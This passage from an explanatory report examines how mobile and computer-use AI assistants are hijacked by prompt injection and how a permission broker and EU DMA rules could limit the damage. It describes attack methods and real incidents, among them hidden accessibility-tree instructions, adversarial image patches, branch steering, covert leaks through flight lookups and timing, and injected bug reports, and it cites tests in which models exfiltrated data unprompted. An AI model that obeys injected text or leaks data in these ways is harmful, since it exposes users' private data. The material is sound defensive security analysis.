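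*MIRAGE* (2026) tested attacks of this kind on five agents, using screenshots from ten popular mobile apps and eleven attacker goals. All five agents were vulnerable. Realistic-looking attacks were no more likely to succeed than crude ones, so a filter for odd-looking content would miss many attacks that work. Each test used one screenshot and one step, so the results don't show whether an agent would have corrected itself later. *MIRAGE* also didn't measure how often the agents tapped the wrong thing on clean screens, so some apparent successes may have been ordinary mistakes. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) addresses the single-step limitation with a benchmark that runs whole tasks in real Android apps, where the user is honest and only the apps' content is hostile.

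Some hostile content is invisible to the user. In *Not an A11y* (2026), researchers built an Android app that displayed harmless text but put a malicious instruction in its accessibility tree, where an agent could read it. This attack requires the user to install a hostile app. The paper also covers injection through notifications, which an attacker can sometimes trigger by sending a message.

An attack doesn't need to contain an instruction. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) added decoy icons to screenshots from Windows, macOS and Linux. In the paper's examples, agents including Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked outside the correct target, usually near a decoy. A detector that looks for commands would find nothing in these images. The researchers edited the screenshots directly, though, whereas a real attacker would need a way to place icons in the right part of the interface.

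Attackers can also hide a signal in a picture. *AgentHijack* (2026) trained small image patches to make an agent issue commands such as copying a file or stopping a service, then displayed them on web pages. The patches often changed what the model wrote. Many of those outputs failed because the agent's software couldn't parse them as valid actions or couldn't carry them out, but some attacks did affect the test machines. The attacker had to train each patch for a particular model and its software's parsing rules. The parsing failures suggest that a broker should reject badly formed actions instead of guessing what the agent meant.

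### Defences that look for attacks

Telling an agent to ignore suspicious content does little to protect it from hostile pop-ups. *GhostEI-Bench* (2025) reviews earlier work in which pop-ups got past such warnings, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a similar result. The 2026 study tested a computer-use agent on 234 web pages with pop-ups from VPI-Bench, an existing test whose pop-ups state their instructions openly. Without a defence, the agent's first click landed on the pop-up 71.8% of the time. With a warning in the agent's prompt, the rate was between 62.4% and 75.6%, depending on which of three warnings was used.

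Four specialised defences did far better, reducing the rate at which agents clicked on pop-ups to between 0% and 7.3%. The researchers then tested the same defences against their own attack pages, and the agents carried out the attacker's goal about 92% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts initial clicks and the second counts completed attacks. In tests with an undefended browser agent, the agent tried to follow the pop-up in 98.8% of runs but completed its instructions in only 35.1%. When the researchers scored both kinds of attack by completion, their own pages still succeeded more often than the pop-ups.

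A defence that works on a known set of attacks may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who tries something else. Google offers developers an optional scan of screenshots for hidden instructions. The experiment is a reason not to make any such detector the main protection, although it doesn't show how well Google's scan works.

### Planning before the agent sees the screen

CaMeL plans before reading untrusted text, which is harder when an agent works through the screen because it normally looks at each screen to decide where to tap next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* has the planning model write the whole plan in advance, with a branch for every situation it expects. The plan for a flight-tracking site might include one branch for a cookie notice and another for a page with several matching flights. A second model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies.

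An attacker can't add steps to this plan but can still influence which branch the agent takes. If a fake button leads the second model to judge that the page needs a different link, the agent will follow a legitimate branch to a malicious site. This attack is called branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence called COBRA, which sets limits on each branch before the agent starts. The limits cover web requests triggered by clicks and the agent's calls to MCP tools. For the flight errand, a branch that looks up an arrival time might be allowed to contact only the tracking service.

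COBRA shows one way for a broker to regain some of the control it loses when an agent works through the screen. The broker may not be able to interpret a click, but it can check the web request the click produces. This works better for websites than for phone apps. A messaging app contacts the same company's server whether a text is going to Ana or the stranger, so limiting which servers it can contact can't allow one text and block the other.

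### Who may refuse automation

App developers choose what agents can do through structured actions, but screen automation largely removes that choice. Google tells developers that an app needs no changes to work with Computer Control, and its guide mentions no way to opt out. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which explains the July 2026 decision obliging Google to open Computer Control to rivals, reflects the same difference. It describes structured integration as covering tasks that both the app and the user have chosen to make available, but mentions only the user's consent for screen automation.

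App makers have some good reasons to object to agents operating their apps. A bank may treat simulated taps as a sign of fraud, and a restaurant may have to refund an order that an agent got wrong. They also have commercial reasons, since an agent doesn't look at advertisements or suggested extras. The Commission argues that developers will gain engagement because assistants will bring people to their apps. That seems more likely for a small taxi company than for a large one whose customers already open its app.

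App makers can already resist agents that work through the screen. Android lets an app mark a window as secure, which keeps its contents out of ordinary screenshots, and banking apps often use this. An app can also try to detect and block automated behaviour. Blunt measures may affect people who use assistive technology, and they override a choice the user has made about their own account. It would be better for the broker to let apps protect particular screens, such as payment and password pages, and leave the rest to the user. The assistant's provider can also restrict access, as Google allows an assistant to limit which apps it automates, and Gemini supports only selected ones.

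### Can structured actions replace screen automation?

Google already treats the screen as a fallback. Gemini completes a task through a connected app, meaning one linked to it through a separate integration, when it can, and screen automation doesn't work on apps that are available this way. Developers who dislike screen automation therefore have a reason to offer an integration, which gives them back some control over what Gemini can do.

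For common tasks, structured actions could replace screen control fairly soon. The Commission's examples are sending a message, creating a note and scheduling a meeting, and its decision covers Gmail, Calendar, Messages and several other Google apps. These include the apps where a hijacked agent could do the most harm in the flight errand. Probably only a small share of apps offer functions to agents so far, because developers must apply to a preview programme before Gemini can use theirs. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* explains that Computer Control works without any code from developers. Many developers will therefore choose to do nothing, particularly for old apps or unusual features, so agents will need the screen for some tasks for years.

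An agent that can use both structured requests and the screen has a new way around the broker. If the broker refuses a structured request to text an unknown number, the agent could open the messaging app and type the same text there. The broker therefore has to apply the same limits to both routes. The simplest rule is to block agents from using an app through the screen once that app offers structured actions for sensitive tasks.

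The flight errand could work this way, with the screen needed for at most one step. The assistant would search Ana's messages and add the calendar event through structured actions. If the flight-tracking service offered no structured actions, the assistant would open its website on a virtual display, in a browser with no saved logins. Hostile text on that site could still give the assistant a false arrival time, but the display would have no messaging app for it to open.

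## Can a broker stop a hijacked agent from sending data out?

A broker can stop a hijacked agent from copying private data to a recipient the user hasn't approved if every route off the device passes through the broker and the data is labeled correctly. It can't stop an agent from misusing an approved recipient, and it can only limit how much the agent reveals through the choice and timing of permitted actions. It also can't keep data from an agent provider that needs it to run its model, unless the model runs on the device or on a server whose software the device can verify. Models have become much harder to hijack, but in a November 2026 test by Google DeepMind, AI attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of scenarios.

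### The three conditions for a leak

The stranger in the flight example can steal a login code only if the assistant can read private data, reads text an attacker could have written, and can send data somewhere the attacker can get it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent with all three properties. An email tool can supply all three by itself, since it can read private messages, receive mail from anyone, and send mail out.

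The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. An agent can leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link, because a web address can carry data. Willison points out that companies have usually fixed leaks in their own products by closing such routes, but they can't protect users who combine tools from different sources. This is a good argument for a broker, because a messaging app, a browser and a calendar may each be safe alone, and only a layer that handles requests to all of them can refuse a request that would make the combination unsafe.

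Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions must be approved by a person or validated by another reliable check. The third capability is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers deleting files and making payments.

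Meta allows an agent to swap properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any. The flight errand needs the opposite order, because the assistant has to find the flight number in the user's messages before it can look up the flight. The errand therefore needs all three properties, so the lookup has to be checked. The broker can do this without asking the user by limiting what a lookup may contain.

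Each control weakens a different condition, and each has a cost:

| Control | Condition it weakens | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Search only Ana's recent messages | Private data and untrusted content | The agent misses a flight number that someone else forwarded |
| Browse without saved logins | Private data | The agent can't use the user's online accounts |
| Send only to fixed recipients | The way out | The agent can't contact anyone new |
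| Show each message before sending it | The way out | The agent can't finish the task while the user is away |
| Check labels before each action | The combination of all three | Some legitimate tasks fail, as in the tests of CaMeL and FIDES |
| Detect attacks, or train the model to resist them | Untrusted content, but not reliably | The agent sometimes ignores or blocks harmless text |

Controls on outgoing data have to cover every channel. Pirch and colleagues recommend applying the same limits to web browsing, email, messaging, shell commands and add-ons, since an attacker will otherwise use whichever one is open. Of the four agents they examined, only NemoClaw fully filtered network traffic. IronClaw limited some tools to a list of permitted addresses, and OpenClaw and Nanobot had no network filter.

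### How often attacks succeed against current models

The most widely reported figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which runs public contests in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan selected about 1,800 contest attacks that had worked on several models. The attacks try to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The benchmark measures the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a set number of attempts.

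Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a success rate for prompt injection attacks of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same week, reports 8.5% for 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are not strictly comparable because OpenAI tested a version with its safeguards on, while Anthropic turned off its specific protections against prompt injection but kept other classifiers that can pass a request to an older model.

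Both figures probably understate the danger from a determined attacker. The attacks come from a fixed collection, and Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not targeted, because attacks tend to work better on the models people wrote them for. A real attacker could buy a phone, install the same assistant and practise on it.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested this more demanding situation at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 AI agents worked in teams to try to hijack a target model. They shared notes, looked up the best attempts so far and revised their own, making up to 320 attempts in total. An attack succeeded if the target made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request, with almost exactly the right inputs. In one scenario, a user booked a tutoring session and the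 attackers tried to make the model record a blood pressure reading.

| Target model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive attack by AI agents | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |
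| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Adaptive attack by AI agents | 150 / 320 | 66% / 90% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | Adaptive attack by AI agents | 150 / 320 | 95% / 99% |

The attacks in the adaptive test had mostly harmless goals, so the test doesn't measure data theft. A model that would record a blood pressure reading might still refuse to send out a password. The researchers chose such goals to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises danger. They also turned off the defences that Google runs outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, their method hijacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

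A model's resistance also depends on which model attacks it. When weaker Gemini models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon withstood almost everything for 150 attempts, but it failed in 13% of scenarios when the attacker was another copy of itself. A rate measured today may therefore not hold when attackers have better models.

Older results show that attack success depends heavily on the number of attempts and the kind of task. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in early 2026. When the same model worked through a screen, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. Most of the few successful attacks on Fable 5.1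 still occurred during screen use.

### Defences that try to recognise attacks

Near-zero attack rates have not always held up in later tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported almost no successful attacks. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

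Earlier evaluations had mostly replayed known attacks. Nasr and colleagues wrote an attack, ran it against the defence, scored the result and used the score to write the next one. They automated this loop in several ways, including training a model to write attacks, and held a contest with more than 500 people. They gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, not how much computing that would take.

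Two of the defences changed only the agent's prompt. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the agent treats the malicious steps as part of that request.

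Training and detection did no better. The attacks beat a specially trained model, MetaSecAlign, 96% of the time and two detectors more than 90% of the time, according to a summary in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

Later work mostly supports this conclusion. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacking model trained by trial and error against eight defences. None of the leading defences could both resist it and remain useful on harmless tasks, though the tests involved answering questions from documents rather than using tools.

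AI companies have responded by training against attackers that adapt. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to generate training examples, and reports that the average attack success rate per attempt in its own tests fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. Companies also combine defences. Anthropic's products scan tool results for injected instructions, and Claude Code's auto mode separately checks outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both. This is progress, and the 2025 results don't show that current models are as easy to beat as the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. But Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't rely only on hardening the model.

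### Adaptive attacks on limits outside the model

When a broker enforces fixed rules, an attacker who has persuaded the model must still achieve the goal using only requests the rules permit. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have tested such rules mainly against fixed attacks, the same method that made the earlier defences look strong.

They therefore wrote an adaptive attack on Progent, meant to make a malicious action look routine so that the model that writes Progent's rules would add a rule allowing it. Progent reduced the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack's rate was 2.6%. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

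This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a skilled attacker. The researchers used one hand-written attack and a small open model, and they suspect the attack's milder wording made the agent less likely to obey it. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind. The test of Flowsh against an attacker who could dictate the model's output was harder, but also small.

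*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two approaches more directly. An AI attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from models under nine combinations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each response before delivering it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, each model in the cross-model test held only three secrets, and a filter can look for a few known strings far more easily than for everything private on a phone.

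### Leaks from real products

Most publicly known leaks from AI assistants are demonstrations by security researchers. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and says the companies fixed almost all the flaws promptly.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers an official MCP server that lets agents work with a user's account. In 2025, researchers showed that it met all three conditions. It let an agent open the user's private code, publish proposed changes, and read public issue reports, which anyone can write. A hostile report could therefore lead an agent to publish private code.

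A broker could have stopped this. If the task concerned one public project, a capability for that project alone would have kept private code out of reach. If the task also needed private code, a label check would have blocked the agent from putting that code in a public proposal. But the broker would have had to identify which project each call concerned. If it had approved the whole MCP server once, and the server held a token for the whole account, the broker would not have prevented the leak.

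Willison also describes an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page that looked like a technical guide contained instructions in tiny text. These instructions led the agent to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

A broker that checked the labels on outgoing addresses would have blocked that last step, and so would a short list of permitted sites. But a programming tool that runs as an ordinary desktop program can bypass the broker. In the theft of a login code from Perplexity's Comet browser, the email account, the hostile comment and the reply that carried the code were all inside the browser, so a broker that controls only access between apps could not have separated them. The browser would have to enforce the broker's rules on each site, or run the agent without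 the user's logins.

A third case caused actual harm. According to AgentWiki, which cites Willison, an attacker put instructions in the title of a bug report for Cline, an AI coding tool. A bot that sorted the reports followed the instructions, and the attacker obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software and released a malicious version. A broker on users' devices would not have helped, because the bot ran in the project's own automated systems. The same principle of limiting an agent's access to what its task requires would have helped there, since sorting bug reports doesn't require publishing credentials.

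### Permitted recipients

Even if a broker has no bugs and no agent can bypass it, data can still reach the wrong person through a recipient the user has approved. An attacker may have taken over the recipient's account, or strangers may be able to read what the agent posts to an approved service. Permission to contact GitHub, for example, covers both the user's private project and the attacker's public one. A broker should therefore define recipients as particular accounts, documents or projects rather than companies or websites.

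Agents also disclose data without being hijacked. OpenAI gave its models difficult workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and recorded data exfiltration in 14.1% of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Instructing the models to ask for confirmation before certain actions reduced Sol's rate to 8.8% but didn't reduce Astra's, which was 4.5%. A label check would catch a document sent to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but would miss an agent sending Ana the wrong one of two documents she is allowed to read.

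### Leaks through choices and timing

An agent can leak data through its choice of actions, without copying the data into a message. Suppose a hijacked assistant knows a six-digit login code and is allowed to look up flights on a tracking service that the attacker can monitor. It could put the first four digits in one flight number and the last two in another. Both requests would look valid and would fall within the limit of three requests in the example grant for the flight errand.

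If an agent takes *n* actions and an observer can distinguish *k* versions of each, the agent can leak at most *n* log₂ *k* bits this way. A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits and a four-digit flight number about 13, so an agent can leak the code by looking up two flights. It can also leak the code through the timing of four messages, because each reveals up to 6 bits if the observer can tell in which minute of an hour it arrives.

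A broker's limits are still worthwhile. At 13 bits per lookup, an agent would need about 1.8 million lookups to copy 3 megabytes of messages, so limiting it to three prevents it from sending out the message history. That limit can't guarantee the safety of a short secret. To protect login codes, the broker has to stop the agent from reading them or refuse lookups whose inputs or timing could depend on them.

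CaMeL's developers found leaks like these in their own system. Narisetty and colleagues note that one came from indirect dependencies between values and another from errors that an attacker could trigger. If a program stops when a private value meets some condition, anyone who can see that the next step didn't happen learns something about that value. A broker could hide errors from outsiders and send messages at fixed times, but that would make agents slower and harder to use.

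### Wrong labels, approvals and replies

Labels can be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues say that none of the systems they surveyed explains well enough how to assign the first labels on real data. Most treat whatever the user types as trusted, but users paste in text from emails and websites. In its deployed form, FIDES also treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. It would be safer for a broker to treat unlabelled data as private and untrusted, because a missing label would then make a task fail, which the developer is likely to hear about, instead of causing a leak that may go unnoticed.

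Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text, such as "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar". Current systems often ask the user to approve the action, but an attacker can then try to deceive the user instead of the model. Users also approve too much, particularly after many prompts. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled way to tell which of them a system can secure.

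A hijacked agent could also leak data through its reply to the user. It could put a login code in a link's address, and the user would send the code by tapping the link. An image at such an address could leak the code as soon as the app displayed the image. Google lists removing suspicious links among Gemini's defences. A broker can't rely on every provider to do this, because the provider's own app displays the reply. The broker could instead stop that app from contacting any server except the provider's, and show the full address before opening a link.

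### The agent provider as recipient

The controls described so far limit what reaches outsiders, but an assistant that uses a remote model sends data to its provider as part of its normal work. A label check can't block this transfer without blocking the task. Once the data is on the provider's server, the broker can't control whether the provider stores it, trains on it or shows it to staff.

The provider receives less data when the phone runs the search and keeps the message text in local variables. But it still learns what the user asked for and which steps followed, in this case that someone named Ana is arriving by plane.

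Running the whole model on the device would keep this information from the provider too, but only if the operating system enforces this, because the provider's app could still upload what a local model reads. The broker would have to run the model in a sandbox with no network access and check everything that leaves the sandbox. The provider would also have to put its model on users' devices, where competitors could try to copy it.

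Local models also have less computing power, which limits the tasks they can do, and they may be easier to hijack. All three open-weight models that Kurakin and colleagues tested failed in 99% of scenarios at the full number of attempts. Those models aren't representative of ones designed for phones, but the result is a reason not to assume that local models are secure. Local processing keeps data from the provider, but a hijacked agent could still text that data to a stranger.

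Attested cloud processing is a compromise that allows a larger model. A chip in the server records and signs a fingerprint of the software that starts there. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of software versions that outside experts can inspect. It then encrypts the data so that only a server running that software can read it. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, for its own AI features in 2024.

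Attestation proves which software a server is running, but not that the software is harmless. If the approved version keeps logs or forwards text to a search service, the fingerprint will still match, so experts have to inspect each version. Users also have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the hardware. Attestation doesn't make the model any harder to hijack, either. To limit what a hijacked model can do, the server should connect only to the phone, so that every action the model requests has to go through the broker.

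With an ordinary remote model, the user can rely only on promises, law, contracts and audits.

### Guarantees and lower attack rates

A more resistant model and a correct broker offer different kinds of protection. If a hostile text has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each assistant that reads it, and a million assistants read it, the attacker can expect to hijack about 1,000. The real number could be much higher or lower, because an attack that works on one copy of a model often works on others, and attackers will reuse successful ones.

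A guarantee holds for anything the model writes, however clever the attack, as long as its assumptions are true. The main assumptions are that agents can't bypass the broker, the broker's code is correct and the labels are right. Some systems assume more. Ji and colleagues, for example, assume that tools come from a trusted source and that agents exceed their rights only when hostile input prompts them. The second assumption is risky when the agents come from competing providers.

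The broker's controls and the model's own resistance to hijacking work best together. The model's resistance matters most where the broker can't guarantee protection, and also against attacks that only mislead the user.

| How data could leave | Can a broker prevent it? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies data to an unapproved recipient | Yes | Complete control of outgoing routes, and correct labels |
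| The agent sends data to an approved recipient who misuses it | No, but a narrow grant limits the loss | Recipients defined as particular accounts or documents |
| The agent's choices or timing reveal data | Only partly; it can limit the amount | Few permitted actions with few variations, and no access to short secrets |
| A label allows the wrong reader | No | Private and untrusted as the default labels |
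| The user approves a harmful disclosure | No, unless a fixed rule forbids it | Rare prompts that show the actual data and recipient |
| A link or image in the reply carries data | Yes for images; links also depend on the user | Control of the app's network access and of how links open |
| The provider keeps data it received for the task | No with an ordinary remote model | A local model without network access, or an attested server that deletes the data |

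## Who should run the broker when its owner sells a competing agent?

The platform owner has to run the part of the broker that enforces decisions, because it controls the operating system. But it shouldn't decide alone which rivals qualify, and its own agent should go through the same checks. EU law already requires Apple and Google to give rival assistants the access their own assistants have, with a narrow exception for protecting the system. In response, Apple decided to release iOS 27 in the EU without Siri AI. The EU has ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rivals, almost all of them fully by August 2027, and Google has asked an EU court to annul the order.

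### Article 6(7) and its exception

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, puts duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS and iPadOS, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one for Android. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' services and devices work effectively, and free of charge, with the same operating system features that its own can use. The aim is to prevent self-preferencing, in which a platform owner uses its control to favour its own products.

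Article 6(7) ties rivals' access to that of the owner's own assistant and sets no minimum level. If Siri AI can search the user's messages for Ana's flight number, a rival assistant must be able to do so just as effectively. If Apple gives no assistant that ability, including its own, rivals can't demand it under Article 6(7).

The exception lets a gatekeeper restrict this access to protect its system's integrity, but only through "strictly necessary and proportionate" steps that it can justify. Hiding password fields from every agent would probably pass this test. Barring all rivals from messages because one might be hijacked would probably fail, since the gatekeeper's own assistant can be hijacked too and granting narrower access would reduce the danger.

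The scope of "integrity" is less clear. In March 2025 the Commission decided how Apple must open iOS to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the later Android decision, the Commission read the exception narrowly in the Apple decision. It found that legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as justifications. It also ruled that a gatekeeper can't exclude others merely on the assumption that only the gatekeeper can be trusted.

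On that reading, much of what a broker does might fall outside the exception. A hijacked assistant that texts out a login code harms the user's privacy, but the operating system keeps working as designed. Other EU privacy and security laws still apply, as the European Commission notes, but they don't specify how much a platform owner may restrict a competitor on security grounds. Apple (2026), in its response to the Commission's draft measures for Android, argues that such a narrow reading leaves the exception with almost no practical effect. It also cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of operating systems to limit the ways an attacker could get in.

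### Apple's Trusted System Agent

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27. Apple Watches in the EU wouldn't get it either, because they depend on a paired iPhone. EU users could still have it on the Mac and on Apple's headset, whose operating systems the Commission hasn't designated under the DMA.

In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple says it delayed the launch because regulators would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. A rival could then read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user continuously watching. Apple adds that researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. The attacks described earlier in this report support that part of its argument.

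Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which rival assistants would reach the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. Apple says the Commission rejected this plan and every other proposal Apple made.

The Commission replied that Apple had sought an exemption from the law. Press reports also said that the Trusted System Agent had not been built and that the Commission found the proposal short on detail. If so, regulators had little more than a promise to assess. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, noted in August that a Commission Q&A page gave a rather different account from Apple's of who was blocking Siri AI. The DMA allows Apple to launch an assistant but attaches a duty to the launch, and Apple chose to delay rather than accept the duty as the Commission interprets it.

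The 18-month delay was a serious obstacle because Siri AI would have had the deepest access on the iPhone while rivals waited. People tend to keep using the assistant they start with, so an early lead could last. A delay alone might have been acceptable, though, because the Commission later gave Google just over a year to open most Android features and two years for one of them, and Gemini keeps its access in the meantime. But Google's deadlines are binding, apply to listed features and come with progress reports, whereas Apple has not published a schedule.

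### What is known about the design

Very little of the Trusted System Agent's design is public. Apple's June announcement describes it in one sentence. The fullest account is probably a few paragraphs proposing a "trusted OS agent" in the response Apple submitted to the Android draft four weeks earlier. The similar name and purpose suggest that this is the same idea, though Apple hasn't said so.

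In that proposal, a rival assistant would send its request to Apple's agent, which would translate it into actions on the phone, instead of reading personal data or controlling apps directly. Apple's agent could narrow the request, limit the data it returned, keep some screens off limits, check a proposed action and ask the user to confirm it. Apple would give rivals ways to be summoned and to appear on screen equivalent to those of its own assistant. Apple argues that rivals could then compete on the quality of their AI and design instead of on privileged access, and would have less software to build.

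For the flight errand, the rival might ask Apple's agent to find Ana's flight number and receive only the number. This would be much better than giving the rival the whole message history, because the provider would get almost no private data and the stranger's hidden instructions would never reach its model.

Those instructions could still reach Apple's model. Apple calls its proposed agent "AI-native", which suggests that a language model would interpret requests and perhaps read the messages. That model would have more authority than the rival it served. If the stranger's text hijacked it, the broker itself would become the confused deputy. Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor also require complete testing, which is difficult with a language model. Apple could reduce this danger by using ordinary code to enforce limits on its model, but it hasn't said whether it would.

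Rivals would also depend on how well Apple's agent interpreted their requests. If Apple's agent mistakenly returned last spring's flight or refused an ambiguous request, the user would probably blame the rival. A structured action with typed inputs makes such failures, and disputes about who caused them, less likely.

Apple has not published a developer interface for the Trusted System Agent, a list of requests it would accept or rules for refusing requests. It is also unclear what records the agent would keep and whether Siri AI would have to go through it. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the agent would be safer than direct access or fair to rivals.

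Talks continued after the announcement, with a video call on 30 June between Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. Siri AI was still blocked when Stanciuc (2026) reported the call in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of an agreement or a launch date.

### The Android decision

The Commission took a different route with Google, opening specification proceedings on 27 January 2026. This six-month procedure spells out what a gatekeeper must do to comply with the DMA. The Commission published draft measures in April, consulted other companies and adopted its decision on 16 July. The measures are binding, but the procedure doesn't determine whether Google has broken the law and can't lead to a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability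 on Android* (2026).

The Commission's main reason is that Gemini has access that user-installed assistants don't. This affects the roughly 60% of mobile users in Europe who have an Android device. The Commission's decision covers 11 features in four groups. *Keeping the Gate* counts 12, apparently because it lists access to Google's own apps separately.

| Group | Feature | What rival assistants gain | May Google set eligibility conditions? |
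|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation bar | The user can open them from any app | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake words | The user can call them by voice, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' data on the phone | They can search data that apps and the user have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | They can offer suggestions unasked, based on the screen or location | Yes |
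| Context | Ambient data | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | They can run actions that apps offer, including several of Google's apps | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | They can operate apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | They can change settings such as brightness and Bluetooth | Yes |
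| Resources | System-level on-device models | They can use models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | Their own on-device models | These models get the same hardware access as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | They can keep working when the user isn't looking at them | No |

Google must make each feature as effective for rivals as it is for its own services. It can't add friction or needlessly cumbersome settings, or reserve a feature for the default assistant. The last rule matters because Android has given central access to apps' data only to the default assistant, and only one assistant can be the default at a time. Scott Morton (2026) explains in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that no rival could therefore use this data alongside Gemini.

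The measures apply to other manufacturers' Android phones as well as Google's own. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must make it available to rivals at the same time as Gemini. Users decide which assistants to install and can deny any assistant access to any feature.

Access to on-device models could help privacy as well as competition. A rival could use Gemini Nano to find the flight number in the message on the phone, then send only that number to its own servers. But the decision doesn't require this, and a rival could still upload the whole message.

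### Certification and dates

For the five features marked "yes" in the table, Google may admit only assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. The standards must be objective and treat providers alike, and Google can't add commercial conditions. The European Commission says independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google. Services that aren't AI assistants can apply through a separate process.

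Google keeps considerable control over this process. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis of the measures, Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certification and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant based on a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm, but the measures set no clear standard for that evidence.

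The Commission has set these deadlines:

- By 1 February 2027, Google must publish draft terms for the certification programme.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications, each of which must receive an answer within four weeks.
- By 1 August 2027, it must open the features, in Android 18.
- By 1 August 2028, in Android 19, it must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

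A rival that applies in May could therefore have its certificate before the features open. The Commission's April draft had set most deadlines for January 2027, so rivals will wait longer than first proposed.

The list of five leaves out ambient data, the live input from the microphone, camera and screen, although a screen can show a login code or a private conversation. Rivals will get this data under the same consent rules as Google's services. Apple warned in May that such feeds are exactly what spyware needs. Google could still propose a protective measure under the general exception in Article 6(7), but would have to show that the measure was strictly necessary.

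### From the draft to the final decision

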